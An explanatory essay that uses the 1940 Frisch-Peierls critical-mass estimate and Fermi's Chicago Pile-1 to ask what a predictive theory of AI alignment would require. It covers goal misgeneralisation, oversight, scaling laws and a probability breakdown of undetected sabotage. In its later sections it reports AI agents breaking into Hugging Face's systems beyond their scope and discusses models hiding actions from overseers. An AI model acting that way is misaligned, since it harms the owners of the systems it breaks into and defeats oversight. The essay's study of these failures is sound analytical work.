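# What a Quantitative Predictive Theory of AI Alignment Would Need to Predict

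## The critical-mass estimate and the terms of the alignment problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend, including in situations outside its training. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and then run tests to find out how they behave. A quantitative predictive theory of alignment would use things developers can measure beforehand to calculate a number, such as the chance that the finished system pursues the wrong goals or the amount of checking its work will need. Nobody has such a theory in 2026, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could.

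A calculation of this sort worked in nuclear physics. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of uranium-235. Their estimate was too low by a factor of nearly eighty, but they were right that such a bomb was worth pursuing, which was the question the British government had to decide. They had made a feasibility estimate, a number calculated before building, from separately measured inputs, that shows whether a project can work and at what scale. Their method, and the reason such a large error mattered so little, bear on what a similar estimate for alignment would have to do.

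### Why a small lump of uranium stays quiet

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, it may cause fission, splitting the nucleus into two of comparable size. Each fission releases a great deal of energy and, on average, between two and three neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions after n generations, so at k = 2 about eighty generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235.

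Many neutrons never cause a fission. Some disappear into a nucleus without splitting it, which happens a great deal in natural uranium, because 99.3 percent of it is the heavier isotope uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Others simply leave. A sphere produces neutrons throughout its volume, which grows as the cube of the radius, and loses them through its surface, which grows only as the square. So a small sphere loses most of its neutrons and k stays below 1, however pure the metal. As the sphere gets larger the losses shrink relative to production, until at the critical radius the two balance. The mass of that sphere is the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material in which a chain reaction sustains itself. (The phrase is younger than the idea. Frisch and Peierls, as Physics Today notes, wrote of critical size, critical amount and critical radius.)

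### From three inputs to 600 grams

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published what Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, calls the first numerical estimate of a critical mass for fast neutrons. Perrin's estimate was about 40 metric tons of natural uranium oxide, or 12 tons inside a tamper, a surrounding shell that sends escaping neutrons back. No aircraft could carry that much, and even the 40-ton figure was optimistic because, as Frisch and Peierls pointed out, too many neutrons in ordinary uranium slow down to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them.

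Frisch knew that Niels Bohr had attributed the fission observed with slow neutrons to the rare uranium-235, and early in 1940 he asked Peierls what a large piece of the pure isotope would do. Peierls already had a formula, which he had published the previous October without numbers because he had no reliable values for the inputs. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) used a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, 2.3 neutrons per fission, and a fission cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns). A cross-section is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron.

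The rest is school arithmetic. The atomic weight of 235 and Avogadro's number turn the density into a count of nuclei:

n = 15 × (6.02 × 10²³) / 235 ≈ 3.8 × 10²² per cm³

The mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, is one over the product of that count and the cross-section:

λ = 1 / (nσ) = 1 / (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

Frisch and Peierls assumed that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei to any appreciable extent, so that every hit is a fission. On that assumption, and with 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula puts the critical radius at 0.8 mean free paths. The figure makes sense. If each fission yields 2.3 neutrons, then on average one neutron in 2.3, or 43 percent, must hit something before it gets out. A neutron that starts at the centre of a sphere 0.8 mean free paths in radius has a 55 percent chance of doing so, one that starts near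 the surface has a lower chance, and the average comes out close to what the reaction needs. Hence

R = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

M = 15 × (4/3)π × 2.1³ ≈ 580 g

which they rounded to 600. They thought about a kilogram a suitable size for a bomb. The mean free path also fixed the speed of the reaction: neutrons moving at 10⁹ centimetres per second cover 2.6 centimetres in 2.6 billionths of a second, so eighty generations take about a fifth of a microsecond.

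The formula shows which inputs matter. The radius varies as 1/(ρσ), where ρ is the density, and the mass as ρ times the radius cubed, so

M ∝ 1 / (σ³ρ²)

Doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, an effect that bomb designers later exploited. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025) describes a plutonium core that sat safely at a multiplication factor of 0.78 until an implosion compressed it to 2.5 times its original density. The compression and a tamper together raised the factor to nearly 4. The cross-section has an even stronger effect, since halving it raises the critical mass eightfold. It was also the one input that nobody had measured for fast neutrons in separated uranium-235.

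### The guess that was wrong

The best present value for the fast fission cross-section of uranium-235 is about 1.2 barns, and the critical mass of a bare sphere of the pure isotope is about 46 kilograms. Both figures come from *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a history by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick. Chadwick thinks a measurement made in Paris influenced the guess of 10 barns. That experiment found 10 to 11 barns for natural uranium, but its figure covered all collisions, scattering as well as fission.

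Historians disagree about how bad Frisch's guess of the fission cross-section was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) argues that he "invented" a value twenty times the one known in 1940 and ignored a large scattering cross-section that was also known. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that 10 barns was not an unreasonable choice at the time. Both faults probably came from the assumption, as Frisch and Peierls wrote, that "almost every collision produces fission", which would make the total cross-section nearly all fission and leave almost nothing for scattering.

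Better data existed. Merle Tuve, in Washington, had measured fission in natural uranium with neutrons of 0.6 million electron volts, an energy too low to split much uranium-238. If all of that fission is attributed to uranium-235, which makes up one nucleus in 129 or so, the isotope's fission cross-section is about 0.4 barns. Mark Chadwick finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls seem to have missed this, since Bohr and John Wheeler cited such work in a paper that Peierls knew. But 0.4 barns is only a third of the true value, and using it in the formula above raises the estimated critical mass from 600 grams to more than nine tonnes. Frisch and Peierls were somewhat lucky, because if they had been more careful with the literature but no more careful about scattering, they might have concluded that the bomb was hopeless.

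Leaving out scattering, by contrast, makes the critical mass look larger than it is, because a neutron that bounces takes a crooked path and stays in the metal longer. With the modern density and fission cross-section but still no scattering, the 1940 method gives roughly 190 kilograms, about four times the true value. In uranium-235, a fast neutron travels about 17 centimetres between fissions but only about 4 centimetres between collisions that turn it appreciably.

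Peierls's theory was fairly accurate. In *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Reed put modern inputs, including scattering, into the 1939 equations, which cover two limiting cases, and averaged the two results. The average critical mass was about 14 percent above the 45 kilograms given by standard diffusion theory. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) is more critical, arguing that Peierls set out to improve on Perrin's method and did worse. In either case, the factor-of-eighty error came from the inputs.

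### Why the verdict survived

The government needed to know whether the amount required for a bomb was nearer to kilograms or to Perrin's tens of tonnes, because bombers of the period could carry kilograms but not tens of tonnes. The difference between 0.6 and 46 kilograms did not matter for this question, since even 46 kilograms is almost nine hundred times smaller than 40 tonnes.

The other half of the question was whether anyone could produce the uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls proposed thermal diffusion, in which a uranium gas circulates between a hot wall and a cold one and the lighter isotope collects near the top. They estimated that 100,000 pairs of concentric tubes, each 150 centimetres long and 3 across with a 2-millimetre gap, would yield 100 grams a day of uranium-235 at 90 percent purity. If their figure for the critical mass were right, the plant would produce that much in six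 days. With the true figure, it would need about 460 days, or a month and a half with ten times as many tubes. That is a much bigger undertaking, though still one a country at war might attempt. They said they lacked the experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but that it was "certainly not prohibitive". This was the weakest part of their argument. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that eventually built the bomb, cost $2 billion.

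In the plain-language half of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the only uncertainty. They said that a larger value would add to the technical difficulties and that a small amount of separated uranium would be enough to settle the question. They also described a safe test. Because a sphere slightly below the critical size is harmless, one could bombard spheres of increasing size with neutrons, count how many neutrons came out, and find the critical size without reaching it.

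The correction came quickly. The memorandum led the government to set up the MAUD Committee, whose members included James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron (and no close relation of the Los Alamos historian). He remembered Tuve's result, saw that 10 barns had to be too high and suspected that 0.4 was too low, and began measurements at Liverpool with Frisch. In 1941 the committee put the critical mass at 9 kilograms as the most likely value and 43 as the pessimistic one, and called the bomb "practicable". Mark Chadwick has collected the inputs behind these and later estimates:

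| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, Los Alamos, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

Some of the later accuracy was luck too, since an overestimated cross-section offset an underestimated neutron count. In November 1941, an American committee gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms and still judged the bomb as sure as any untried prediction could be. Nobody built a bare critical assembly of uranium-235 until 1951, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021). So a calculated estimate with a fiftyfold range was precise enough for governments to commit to building the bomb.

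### Chicago Pile-1

In December 1942 a group under Enrico Fermi at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of natural uranium and uranium oxide set into them. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the chain reaction can continue despite the other 99.3 percent of the uranium. The physicists needed a far more precise prediction here, because Fermi wanted the multiplication factor k to be barely above 1 and wanted to know in advance when the pile would reach that point.

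Fermi's group had first built about thirty smaller piles, none large enough to sustain a reaction. From these it worked out the multiplication factor that each arrangement of uranium and graphite would have in an infinitely large pile. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, gives 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for the oxide. A real pile leaks neutrons, so its factor is lower and rises with its size.

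The group then tracked the real pile as it grew, using a method described in Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that later became public. If the materials had a factor of exactly 1 at infinite size, the neutron activity A at the centre of the pile would rise as the square of its effective radius R, and the ratio R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, A rises faster, and the ratio falls to zero at the size where the reaction would sustain itself. Fermi measured a ratio of 390 at the fifteenth layer of bricks, 149 at the thirty-sixth and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. The line through the points reached zero at about the fifty-sixth layer, and the crew stopped at the fifty-seventh. Frisch and Peierls had suggested the same procedure, on a much smaller scale, for spheres of uranium-235.

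The forecast from the design stage had been rougher. The pile reached the critical point at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, because the small piles had led Fermi's group to put the factor k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. An error of less than half a percent in k thus led to an error of a quarter in height, though on the safe side. Fermi did not forecast the often-quoted factor of 1.0006 but measured it in the finished pile with all the neutron absorbers out.

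On the day, Fermi did forecast how the instruments would behave. An assistant drew the last control rod, a strip of neutron-absorbing cadmium, out of the pile in stages. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi pointed each time to the level where the recording pen would settle, and each time it settled there. Before the last withdrawal, he said the trace would climb and not level off, and it climbed.

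It climbed slowly, for a reason Fermi also understood. Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at once, but a small percentage come out later, from the fragments. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than that small share, the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, which slows it down. Accounts differ on the pace. Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about a minute with all the cadmium out. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives two minutes over a 28-minute run, a rise of about 16,000 times. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), Fermi stopped the run within five minutes. In all these accounts, people had time to push a rod back in.

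Yudkowsky and Soares's site puts the share of delayed neutrons at 0.65 percent. Past k = 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, which then doubles within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to control. Fermi knew about this threshold and took his pile only about a tenth of the way to it from k = 1.

Fermi could still have been wrong, because his calculation covered only the effects he knew about. The same website mentions the Castle Bravo test, a thermonuclear explosion three times as powerful as its designers expected because lithium-7, which they had thought inert, reacted. An unknown effect of that kind in the Chicago pile would have appeared only as the power rose. *CP-1 Goes Critical*, another U.S. Department of Energy account, quotes the official historians of the American nuclear programme, who called the experiment a gamble.

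### What AI developers control, and what they get

Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for stopping the development of superhuman AI, claim on their site that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. They give little evidence for this there. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what AI developers set and what results from those choices.

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which produce text and computer code and, with the right connections, take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training is the process that sets them. In the opening stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at every point it assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word.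 If the token that really came next had probability p, the model's loss at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this a vast number of times. No term in the formula stands for honesty, obedience or any other trait. Whatever traits the model ends up with come along with its skill at continuing text.

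Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset or objective. For example, they might collect thousands of good replies to users' requests and train the model to produce similar ones, using the same arithmetic as in pretraining but on different text.

In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own answers instead of learning from model replies. Developers give each answer a number called the reward and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. The reward may come from people who compare answers, from another model that imitates such people's judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The training pipeline consists of all these stages, including their data, objectives and order.

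Reward depends on what a system does, so two systems that give the same answers collect the same rewards, even if they work differently inside. Reward therefore can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same answers. Alignment researchers often use "goal" to mean a stable tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which an observer infers from a system's choices across many situations. A goal in this sense doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of winning because its moves tend toward a win from any position. The observer needs to see many situations because any single choice is consistent with many goals.

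Suppose a developer trains a model to answer medical questions, and doctors score the answers. Training could produce a model that tends to give correct answers, or one that tends to give answers doctors approve of. As long as the doctors can tell right from wrong, the two models behave alike, so observing them on such questions cannot distinguish them. On a question the doctors cannot settle, the first model still gives its best answer, while the second gives whatever sounds most convincing. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that earned reward in training but was not the one its developers intended.

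The harder question is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is later used. Shift can be mild (a new language, a longer document) or drastic, as when a system tested on short exercises gets a week-long task and the power to spend money. Some shift is unavoidable because tests never exactly match real use. An engineer who tests a bridge under half its design load can use a theory of how steel behaves to predict how the bridge will respond to the full load. Nobody has a comparable theory that would use the medical model's answers to questions doctors can check to predict its answers to questions they cannot.

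Oversight means checking and correcting an AI system's work, whether by people or by other AI systems. Examples include the doctors scoring answers during training, an engineer reading a model's code before running it, and a second model screening the first one's actions for signs of misuse. Oversight can partly make up for bad goals, because an overseer who catches a harmful action can block it whatever tendency produced it. But as the medical case shows, overseers can correct only what they can recognise as wrong, and developers increasingly want AI systems to do work that the people in charge could not do or even follow themselves.

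The alignment problem is how to produce a system that behaves as its developers or users intend. This is difficult because training fixes behaviour only on the cases it includes, the system will meet others, and the people checking its work may not be able to tell good work from bad. (Developers and users can want different things, but whose intentions should count is a separate dispute.) Anyone trying to do for alignment what Frisch and Peierls did for the bomb would want to calculate which goals a given training pipeline instils, how far those goals carry over to new situations, or how much oversight is enough for a system of a given ability.

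In 1940 Peierls had a sound formula for critical mass but lacked one good input. Alignment is closer to the opposite case. A developer can record the data, the rewards and every parameter update exactly, but nobody has a formula that predicts a model's goal from those records.

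## What a number must do to settle feasibility

The estimate of 1940 was useful in spite of its error, and a far more accurate number can be useless if it answers a different sort of question. A calculation can settle feasibility if it meets five conditions:

1. It gives a threshold, or the amount of something that a project requires. A critical mass is both.
2. Someone can work it out before building the thing it describes.
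3. Its inputs come from separate measurements, so that a better measurement improves the answer, as James Chadwick's work on the cross-section did.
4. The decision comes out the same across the likely error, as it did across the MAUD Committee's range.
5. It converts into money, time or size of plant, because those are what a government or company has to commit.

### Dividing one unknown by another

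A mass in kilograms does not tell anyone when a bomb will be ready. A reader who posts as sanxiyn explained the missing step in a comment on van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The bomb project, sanxiyn argued, had two unknown parameters, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which a plant could separate the isotope. The schedule followed by division:

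time = mass needed / mass separated per year

Early estimates of the critical mass differed by a factor of ten, so building a bomb could have taken anywhere from one year to ten. Once experiments had fixed the mass, the estimate was about three years using electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends the lighter isotope's path more sharply. People thought there was about an even chance of finishing before the war in Europe ended, but the war ended first.

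The same two unknowns set the cost, as *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out, and the separation rate proved much harder to predict. In 1941 the MAUD Committee expected a bomb to need 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, though it would have worked with less. The committee also expected a plant for ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. It underestimated the operating cost per bomb by a factor of about seventy. Part of that gap arose because each bomb held five or six times as much uranium as planned, but the committee still underestimated the cost per kilogram by a factor of about twelve.

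The physics was sound, but the separation rate depended on engineering that nobody had done yet, which qualifies sanxiyn's claim that success was basically guaranteed given enough time. American and Soviet teams gave up on the centrifuge during the war, and small groups later made it work about fifty times as efficiently as the other methods.

Van Merwijk agreed with sanxiyn that the theory of the bomb was well ahead of today's theory of aligned AI. Nobody can do the division for AI safety, because there is no unit for the amount of safety work an AI system needs or for the rate at which researchers get through it.

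### Opinions, trends, guarantees and audits

In 1939 Niels Bohr, who understood fission as well as anyone, said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. At its peak, by Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project used 0.4 percent of American output and 0.2 percent of the workforce. Bohr's remark contained no inputs that anyone could have measured to correct it. Expert opinion on AI has the same weakness. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, 57 percent of respondents rated the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. A funder should take this seriously as evidence of what informed people believe, but it does not help anyone work out what a solution would require.

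An extrapolated trend has data behind it, but that doesn't make clear when the trend will change. For decades, chip makers planned factories around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though the law gave no indication of when the doubling would slow down. A curve of AI test scores against calendar dates likewise gives no indication of when its trend will change.

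A worst-case guarantee is more ambitious than an estimate because it has to hold for every input a system could receive. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects proofs that such guarantees are hard to obtain. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take impossibly long as the network grows, and no method works for all computer programs. An estimate can succeed where a guarantee is out of reach. Frisch and Peierls calculated what an enormous number of neutrons would do on average, without guaranteeing what any single neutron would do.

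An audit examines a system that already exists. Fermi's 1.0006 came from an audit, and a developer who runs safety tests on a trained model is also doing one. Audits done early and on a small scale can inform an estimate, as Fermi's measurements on thirty small piles did.

### Scaling laws

Machine learning has one set of predictions that resembles Fermi's use of the small piles. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power, or compute, that goes into training:

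L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the pattern held over several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI relied on a law of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI code that was kept out of the training data. It can also be used to estimate how much compute is needed to reach a chosen loss, and therefore the cost. The curve meets all five conditions as an estimate of loss.

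People choose a model for its abilities rather than its loss, though, and abilities can be harder to predict. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this test. A researcher extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

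Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) later argued, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that some apparent surprises come from the scoring. They showed that sudden jumps in ability often disappear when the test gives partial credit. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability q, it passes with probability q¹⁰. As q climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the pass rate goes from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. This makes prediction easier if researchers know which smooth quantity to track. Anyone watching only the finished result could still be surprised by a harmful act that takes ten steps, since it would appear just as abruptly.

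The laws also hold only for the training recipe used to derive them. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

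A few scaling laws come closer to alignment. Developers often train a system against a reward model, which imitates human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), whose result Großmann cites, found that as a system optimises against such a model, the quality of its answers first rises and then falls. When the system picks the best-scoring of many answers, quality follows R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the system has moved from its starting point. Quality then peaks at d = α/2β. The two coefficients change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so this threshold could be calculated in advance. However, the experiments measured "true" quality with a larger reward model in place of human judgments.

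### Would the air burn?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce unprecedented heat, perhaps enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Further calculations soon convinced the physicists, Teller included, that the reaction could not spread this way. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first bombs. Some AI researchers have named the probability of losing control of a highly capable system the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton.

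As with uranium, the question was whether gains would exceed losses, because the fire could spread only if hot air gained more energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei than it lost as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst. They supposed that every collision energetic enough to overcome the electrical repulsion between two nuclei led to fusion, which gave a cross-section of about 2 barns, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic reaction available. Later measurements suggest that the true cross-section stays below 1 barn. Even with these assumptions, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

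The margin narrowed as the temperature rose. The ratio of losses to gains fell to 1.6 a little above 10 million electron volts, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb would have had to heat a huge volume of air to that temperature. The fast helium nuclei from the fusion reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose energy as they escaped, much as a small lump of uranium loses neutrons. Heating a ball of that radius to 10 million electron volts would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium-235, whereas the bombs of 1945 each fissioned about a kilogram of material.

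A feasibility estimate can work without good measurements if every unknown input has a limit and the calculation uses the least favourable value for each. More accurate values could then only widen the margin. An alignment estimate could use the same method, for example by assuming that overseers miss every kind of deception they have never been tested on.

But such a limit covers only the processes someone thought to include. The three physicists admitted a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work. Ord also objects that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the 1942 calculations, and that the people who did them wanted the bomb. He thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1 percent, given the stakes, and doubts that it was.

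### Castle Bravo

Ord's doubts rest on Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the device was the first thermonuclear one that could be used as a deliverable weapon. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, and the lithium was 40 percent lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the heavy hydrogen. The designers counted only on that reaction, but neutrons also produced tritium from the lithium-7, which they had assumed was inert.

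The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, according to Nielsen's essay *Which Future?* (2026), or 5, according to Ord. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious doses of radiation, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

This error was a factor of two and a half, much smaller than the factor of nearly eighty in 1940, but it did far more damage. The designers correctly predicted that the bomb would work, but they were wrong about how large an area it would endanger, and for that prediction a factor of two and a half mattered a great deal. Whether an error is tolerable depends on the decision that rests on it, and decisions about safety usually leave less room for error than decisions about whether to start a project.

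The two errors also had different causes. Frisch's cross-section was an inaccurate value for a quantity everybody knew was in the formula, and better data fixed it. The Castle Bravo calculation left out a whole reaction, and an error range built from the uncertainty of the known inputs would not have accounted for it. Ord adds that the scientists of 1954 had spent longer on their calculation than their predecessors had on whether the atmosphere would ignite, and knew more about thermonuclear reactions.

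### The form an alignment prediction would take

For an AI system, the equivalent calculation would start from a training pipeline T, a model M of a certain size and design, a level of oversight O and a set of deployment situations D. It would give the probability that the system does something in a named class B, with an error range. The probability breaks down into three factors:

P(B | T, M, O, D) = Σ P(g | T, M) × P(attempt | g, D) × P(missed | attempt, g, O)

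The sum runs over g, the goals that training might instil. A theory of which goals a pipeline produces would supply the first factor. The second factor is how often a system with a given goal attempts something in class B once it is in use, and a theory of how trained goals carry over to new situations would supply it. The third is the chance that overseers fail to stop the attempt. It also depends on the goal, because a system that tends to hide its actions is harder to catch.

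Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pipeline instils a bad goal in one run out of twenty, that a model with this goal attempts sabotage in one task out of a thousand, and that overseers miss one attempt in ten. Multiplying these rates gives an average of five undetected acts of sabotage per million tasks, or fifty over ten million tasks. But a developer trains one model and deploys it everywhere, so nineteen developers out of twenty would have none and the other would have about a thousand. This problem doesn't arise in calculating a critical mass, because each neutron's fate is independent of the others'. A useful prediction about alignment would therefore have to give the bad case separately from the average.

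It would also give the share of sabotage attempts that overseers must stop. If the developer could accept at most ten successes even in the bad case, overseers would have to stop at least 99.9 percent of the ten thousand attempts. Given the price of each check, the developer could then work out a budget for oversight.

If each of the three factors is uncertain by about a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about a factor of fifty, not much smaller than Frisch and Peierls's error. That would be precise enough to settle feasibility if the estimate were thousands of times below what the developer could accept, but not if it were close to that limit.

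The developer has to name the class of failure beforehand. Großmann argues that if people call a system misaligned whenever it turns out to have done harm, they can use the word to explain any failure but not to predict one. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what the person could have known at the time. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued because its peers were doing it. An engineer can count failures in a class such as "breaks into a computer system outside the scope of its instructions".

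### Whether alignment is one thing

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung object to the comparison with the Manhattan Project and question five assumptions that often come with talk of "solving" alignment: that alignment is binary, is a natural kind, is mainly a technical and scientific problem, can realistically be achieved, and has a clear operational definition.

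If alignment is not a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever people choose to call it, there may be nothing for a single number to measure. Every atom of uranium-235 has the same nucleus, so one laboratory's measurement of its critical mass holds for the whole world's supply. Alignment may instead come in degrees, and a model that flatters its users, one that sabotages its tests and one that breaks into other people's computers may have no common cause.

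Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that values also shape the field strongly and that researchers handle this badly. Some of the disagreement is about whether a system should be aligned with users' instructions, intentions, interests or something broader. Großmann cites work by Jha and colleagues (2026) showing that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another. The target may also change over time, unlike the critical mass of uranium-235. Nielsen argues that civilisation will have to solve the alignment problem over and over again.

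The best reply is to replace the single number with separate estimates. American regulators have no single measure of whether a nuclear power station is safe, and "safe" is no more a natural kind than "aligned". They estimate how often particular accidents would happen, and one of their benchmarks is damage to the reactor core less than once in ten thousand years of operation. The benchmark reflects a value judgment about acceptable risk, but people who would set it elsewhere can still use the estimated frequency, which is a matter of engineering. A developer could do the same with a handful of classes of failure, such as sabotage, unauthorised access and deceiving overseers, each with its own range and tolerance. Separate numbers would show whether progress on one class made another worse, which a combined score might hide. Großmann himself accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified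 targets under restricted conditions, though he doubts that this extends to open-ended use.

Even with this reply, a list of classes can fail in the same way as the Castle Bravo prediction, because the harm may come from something nobody listed. Adding up the numbers for individual systems also does not give a number for many systems working together. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of several AI agents can reach their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. A developer would have to estimate the group's behaviour directly, treating the group as the system in the formula.

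Friederich and Dung also worry that the Manhattan Project framing may push societies to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. The 1940 estimate did set off a crash programme. A low estimated rate of break-ins could have a similar effect if a company advertised it as proof that its system was aligned.

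## Predicting which goals training instills

To calculate P(g | T, M), the chance that a training pipeline leaves a model with a particular goal, researchers need a way to tell which goal a trained system has. They usually infer it from the system's choices, by repeatedly letting the system bring about either outcome A or outcome B and recording how often each one happens. With enough pairs of outcomes, they can build a preference function, which gives the probability that the system brings about one outcome rather than another. For prediction, a system's goal is its preference function, although researchers have proved that choices can't determine this function without an assumption about how choices follow from preferences.

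People also use "goal" to mean the reward the training program gives, the intention of the developers who chose that reward, or a target the network represents in its parameters. An experiment with a video game showed how far these can differ from what a system pursues.

### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, dodges enemies and collects a coin. The networks saw the screen and chose the moves. They trained on many randomly generated levels, and their only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the networks still ran and dodged competently, but they generally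 ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

The developers wanted the agent to reach the coin, and they correctly rewarded it for doing so. But in every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same 10 points, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Other goals were also consistent with the training record, such as running to the tall wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested that one by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

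The permeable-wall experiment also showed why a target inside the network is a poor guide to behaviour. The training method used an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood against the wall, which suggested that the agent would stay there, but it did not stop. Some researchers worry about a stronger kind of internal target, called mesa-optimisation, in which a network learns to run its own search for actions that serve an objective. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can happen without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments do not demonstrate it.

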